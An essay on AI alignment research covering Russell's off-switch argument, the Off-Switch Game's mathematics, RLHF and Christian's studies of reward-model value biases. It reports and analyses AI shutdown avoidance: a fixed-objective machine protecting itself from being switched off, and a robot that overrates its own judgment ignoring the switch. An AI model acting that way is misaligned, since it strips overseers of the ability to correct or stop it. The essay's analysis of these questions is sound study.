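Russell explained a broader proposal to Carroll in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, episode 94 of Mindscape, released on 27 April 2020. AI researchers usually give a machine an objective to optimize. Russell called this an engineering mistake because it relies on people to specify objectives perfectly. It also gives the machine a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. A machine told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it's dead, Russell said, so it will protect itself even without a survival instinct.

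In his alternative, the machine's only objective is to bring about the future people want, but it starts out uncertain what that is and learns from what people say and do. Suppose someone asks a machine to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels, and it finds that the easiest way is to get rid of the people. A machine with a fixed objective would go ahead, but one that is unsure whether people want to stay alive has a reason to ask first, and it can learn about their preferences from the answer.

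Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the question of switching off into a small mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Take an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

on average, and switching off is worth 0. Now suppose the person knows whether the action is good and will stop it if it's bad. Letting the person decide is then worth

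$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, and nobody had to program obedience into it.

This depends on the person judging correctly. If the person is right with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 10*q* − 4. At *q* = 0.9 that is 5, well above the 2 from acting. At *q* = 0.5, when the person's judgment is no better than chance, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot should act without asking. If the robot gives the action a probability *p* of being good, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 10(*p* + *q* − 1), so waiting is better only when *q* is greater than *p*. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good will therefore defer only to someone who is right more than 95% of the time. Both numbers are the robot's own estimates, so a robot that overrates its judgment, or underrates the person's, will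 ignore the switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot would defer so often that it would be of little use. Later work disputes how to model a fallible person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticizes an earlier version of the game in which an irrational person always picks the worse option, which hardly anyone does.

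Carroll asked whether such a machine would grow more certain over time, and harder to argue with. Russell said that in a sense it would, but that it was unlikely to get very far toward certainty, because people don't know all their own preferences. He had never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't bear to be near, and didn't know which group he would be in. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, reaches certainty only when it is correct, provided that the machine starts by giving some probability to every preference a person might have. Russell admitted that this condition is hard to meet.

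Russell acknowledged other difficulties too. If someone prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage, no machine can satisfy all those preferences, though it can make sure the person gets a pizza. He worried more about preferences that change over time. A machine might have to choose between what someone wants today and what they will want tomorrow, and changing people's preferences might be easier than satisfying them. At the time, the experimental support came from what Russell called "tiny little worlds", in which a simulated person and a simulated robot shared a grid. The robots did ask permission and learn from the person, as he had hoped, but simulated people have stable preferences, which real people lack.

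### Learning from comparisons

A more practical method asks people to judge behavior instead of demonstrating it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of a system at work and asked which was better. (The first author is Paul Christiano, no relation to Brian Christian. Dario Amodei, who helped write up the circling boat, was another author.) A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score *r*, and the scores determine the probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

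$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference between the clips' scores. Equal scores give 50%, while the higher-scoring clip gets about 73% with a gap of 1 and about 88% with a gap of 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If three people in four prefer one clip, the gap settles near 1.1. The system then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward, and produces new clips for people to compare.

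A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips after people spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons between clips of its attempts. Writing a reward function for a backflip is hard, and few people could demonstrate a backflip on a one-legged robot, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. The people comparing clips didn't need to understand the algorithm.

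Developers of language models had a similar problem, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. These models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, which doesn't by itself make them helpful. The method doesn't depend on robot clips, so developers replaced the clips with two answers to the same question. Crowdworkers choose between the answers, following the developer's guidelines on qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model learns from their choices, and developers then train the language model on its scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

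The training usually includes a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In theory, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Here π is the probability that a model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, and the original model is equally likely to give either. The reward model learns a gap of about 0.4 between the two answers' rewards. With β = 5, the tuned model gives the majority's answer 88% of the time. The reward model represented the split correctly, but training exaggerated it. As with the COMPAS scores, somebody has to decide what to do when people disagree, and here the choice of β partly determines the outcome.

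### What Christian found in reward models

After the book, Christian began studying reward models himself, with colleagues at Oxford. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that developers tend to treat these models as disposable, although they contain the most direct record of what the training rewards. The researchers gave ten openly available reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used each model to score every possible one-token answer. A token is a word or fragment of text that a model handles as a unit, and each model had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

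Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. One, built on Google's language model Gemma, gave its highest scores to versions of "love". The other, built on Meta's Llama, scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest-scoring words were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly scraps of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" in the Llama model. Christian and colleagues think such words appear disproportionately in the answers that raters rejected as harmful, which would make this another case of bias from data.

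The human data for comparison came from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had collected about 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users, covering more than 7,000 things.

| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
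| Black people | about 202 | 6,591 |

The average rank correlation between people and models was 0.29, which means that they put roughly 64% of pairs of items in the same order. Between two reward models, it was 0.55, or about 77%. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

Blaming all of this on the models would be unfair. The website's users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they were choosing which item to rank higher, not grading a chatbot's answer. There may be good reason for a reward model to mark down "Human sexual activity" as a reply to a stranger, but that explanation is weaker for "Black people".

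The study also found that the models scored common words higher, which suggested that the reward model had retained something from the original language model. The evidence for this was mixed. On the question about the "best" thing ever, the effect was significant in all ten models, but in only two after the researchers adjusted for common words being more positive. On the "worst" thing, it was significant in eight after the same adjustment.

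Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up the leak in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into "agency" (such as success and ability) and "communion" (such as love and friendship). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma did. The difference was moderate. Even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, 3.67 to 2.33 on average, while the Gemma models had five communion words and no agency words.

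The same difference showed up in the underlying language models before any reward training. To test whether human choices could remove it, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference. Even that much data didn't close the gap between either family and a third, Qwen.

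The answers were only one word long, and the models the researchers trained themselves were small. Still, the experiment isolates the cause well, because only the starting model differed. In the formula for RLHF, the penalty keeps the tuned model close to π<sub>base</sub>, so some influence from the original model is expected there. Christian and colleagues found that the starting model also affects *r*, the part that was supposed to come from people.

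### Carroll on the word "values"

Carroll (2023) argued in *AI Thinks Different*, a solo episode of Mindscape (number 258, 27 November), that the word "values" is misleading when applied to language models. Human values grow out of feelings and motivations, which evolved to keep a body alive and signal when something is wrong. A language model doesn't get hungry or bored. If Carroll opens ChatGPT and types nothing, it doesn't get annoyed, whereas a class of students would if he stood in silence. An order to make paperclips isn't a value either, because values are not "instructions you can't help but follow".

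He did not object to trying to stop AI from harming people, but he thought the people doing that work should call it "AI safety" rather than "value alignment".

This is a weak objection to Christian's problem. The boat in the lagoon had no feelings about racing, and it still went in circles. A company that wants a résumé filter to stop marking down the word "women's" needs to change what the filter does, whether or not the filter feels anything. Carroll would presumably agree, since in the same episode he named parole, hiring and health insurance among the uses of AI that deserve attention right away.

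The objection has more force against the wording of Christian's later research. The 2026 paper ends by comparing a model's "backbone", the engineers' term for the underlying model, with moral backbone in a person. The researchers measured how programs rank words. Someone who concludes that Llama cherishes freedom has made the mistake Carroll warned about, although the rankings are real and can affect what a chatbot writes. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a compromise in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to language models.

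Carroll also used the point against fears of human extinction, arguing that they rest on a mistaken picture of language models as having intelligence, values and goals. Russell had already given him an answer three and a half years earlier, in the coffee example. That argument requires a system that persistently pursues an objective, but the system needn't have feelings. Whether a given language model behaves that way has to be tested by experiment.

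Carroll is also sympathetic to moral constructivism, the view that people build their morals by making their initial inclinations systematic and rational. On this view, teaching a machine human values is harder, because a crowdworker's quick choice between two answers mostly records those inclinations, and the reward model gets none of the reasoning that might have changed the worker's mind.

### Cognitive cousins

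In 2023 Carroll also held that language models could sound human without thinking as humans do. His view has since shifted. In episode 363, *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (Carroll, 2026), released on 10 August, he talked to a University of Michigan professor of philosophy and psychiatry who argues that the models resemble humans in more than their output.

Sripada's evidence comes from effects that psychologists documented in people long ago. Someone who hears a list of words recalls the first and last ones best, and language models also favor the beginning and end of a list. His own laboratory adapted the Stroop task, in which people have to suppress an automatic response. The researchers gave a small Gemma model a rule that swapped the colors, followed by the text "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is". The automatic answer, "red", competed with the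 rule, and the model followed the rule less well when it was very long, much as a person would. Because this model had learned only to predict text, Sripada concludes that prediction alone can produce a division between automatic and deliberate processing that he once attributed to evolution.

Carroll raised the usual counterexamples. Language models were notorious for miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry", which Sripada attributed to their reading tokens instead of letters. They also recommended walking to a nearby car wash, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Sripada admitted that he had been about to give the same answer. He said the harder problem for his position is that a child learns language from perhaps 100 million words, while a model needs at least a thousand times as many. He also said that he was deliberately leaning toward one side of the argument.

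In his introduction, Carroll called the case very persuasive and said it had "shifted my credences in important ways", though further evidence could shift them back. He limited the change to cognition and said this was not the same as calling language models conscious or responsible moral agents. He didn't withdraw his 2023 remarks about values.

Sripada's evidence is compatible with a system that recalls lists and parses sentences exactly as people do but still pursues something harmful, as some people do. On episode 94, Russell had similarly rejected the idea that sufficient intelligence brings concern for human beings. The Stroop result may bear more directly on Christian's work. It showed a habit learned from predicting text competing with an explicit rule. In Christian's experiment, a preference for "love" or "freedom" learned the same way persisted after training on tens of thousands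 of human choices.
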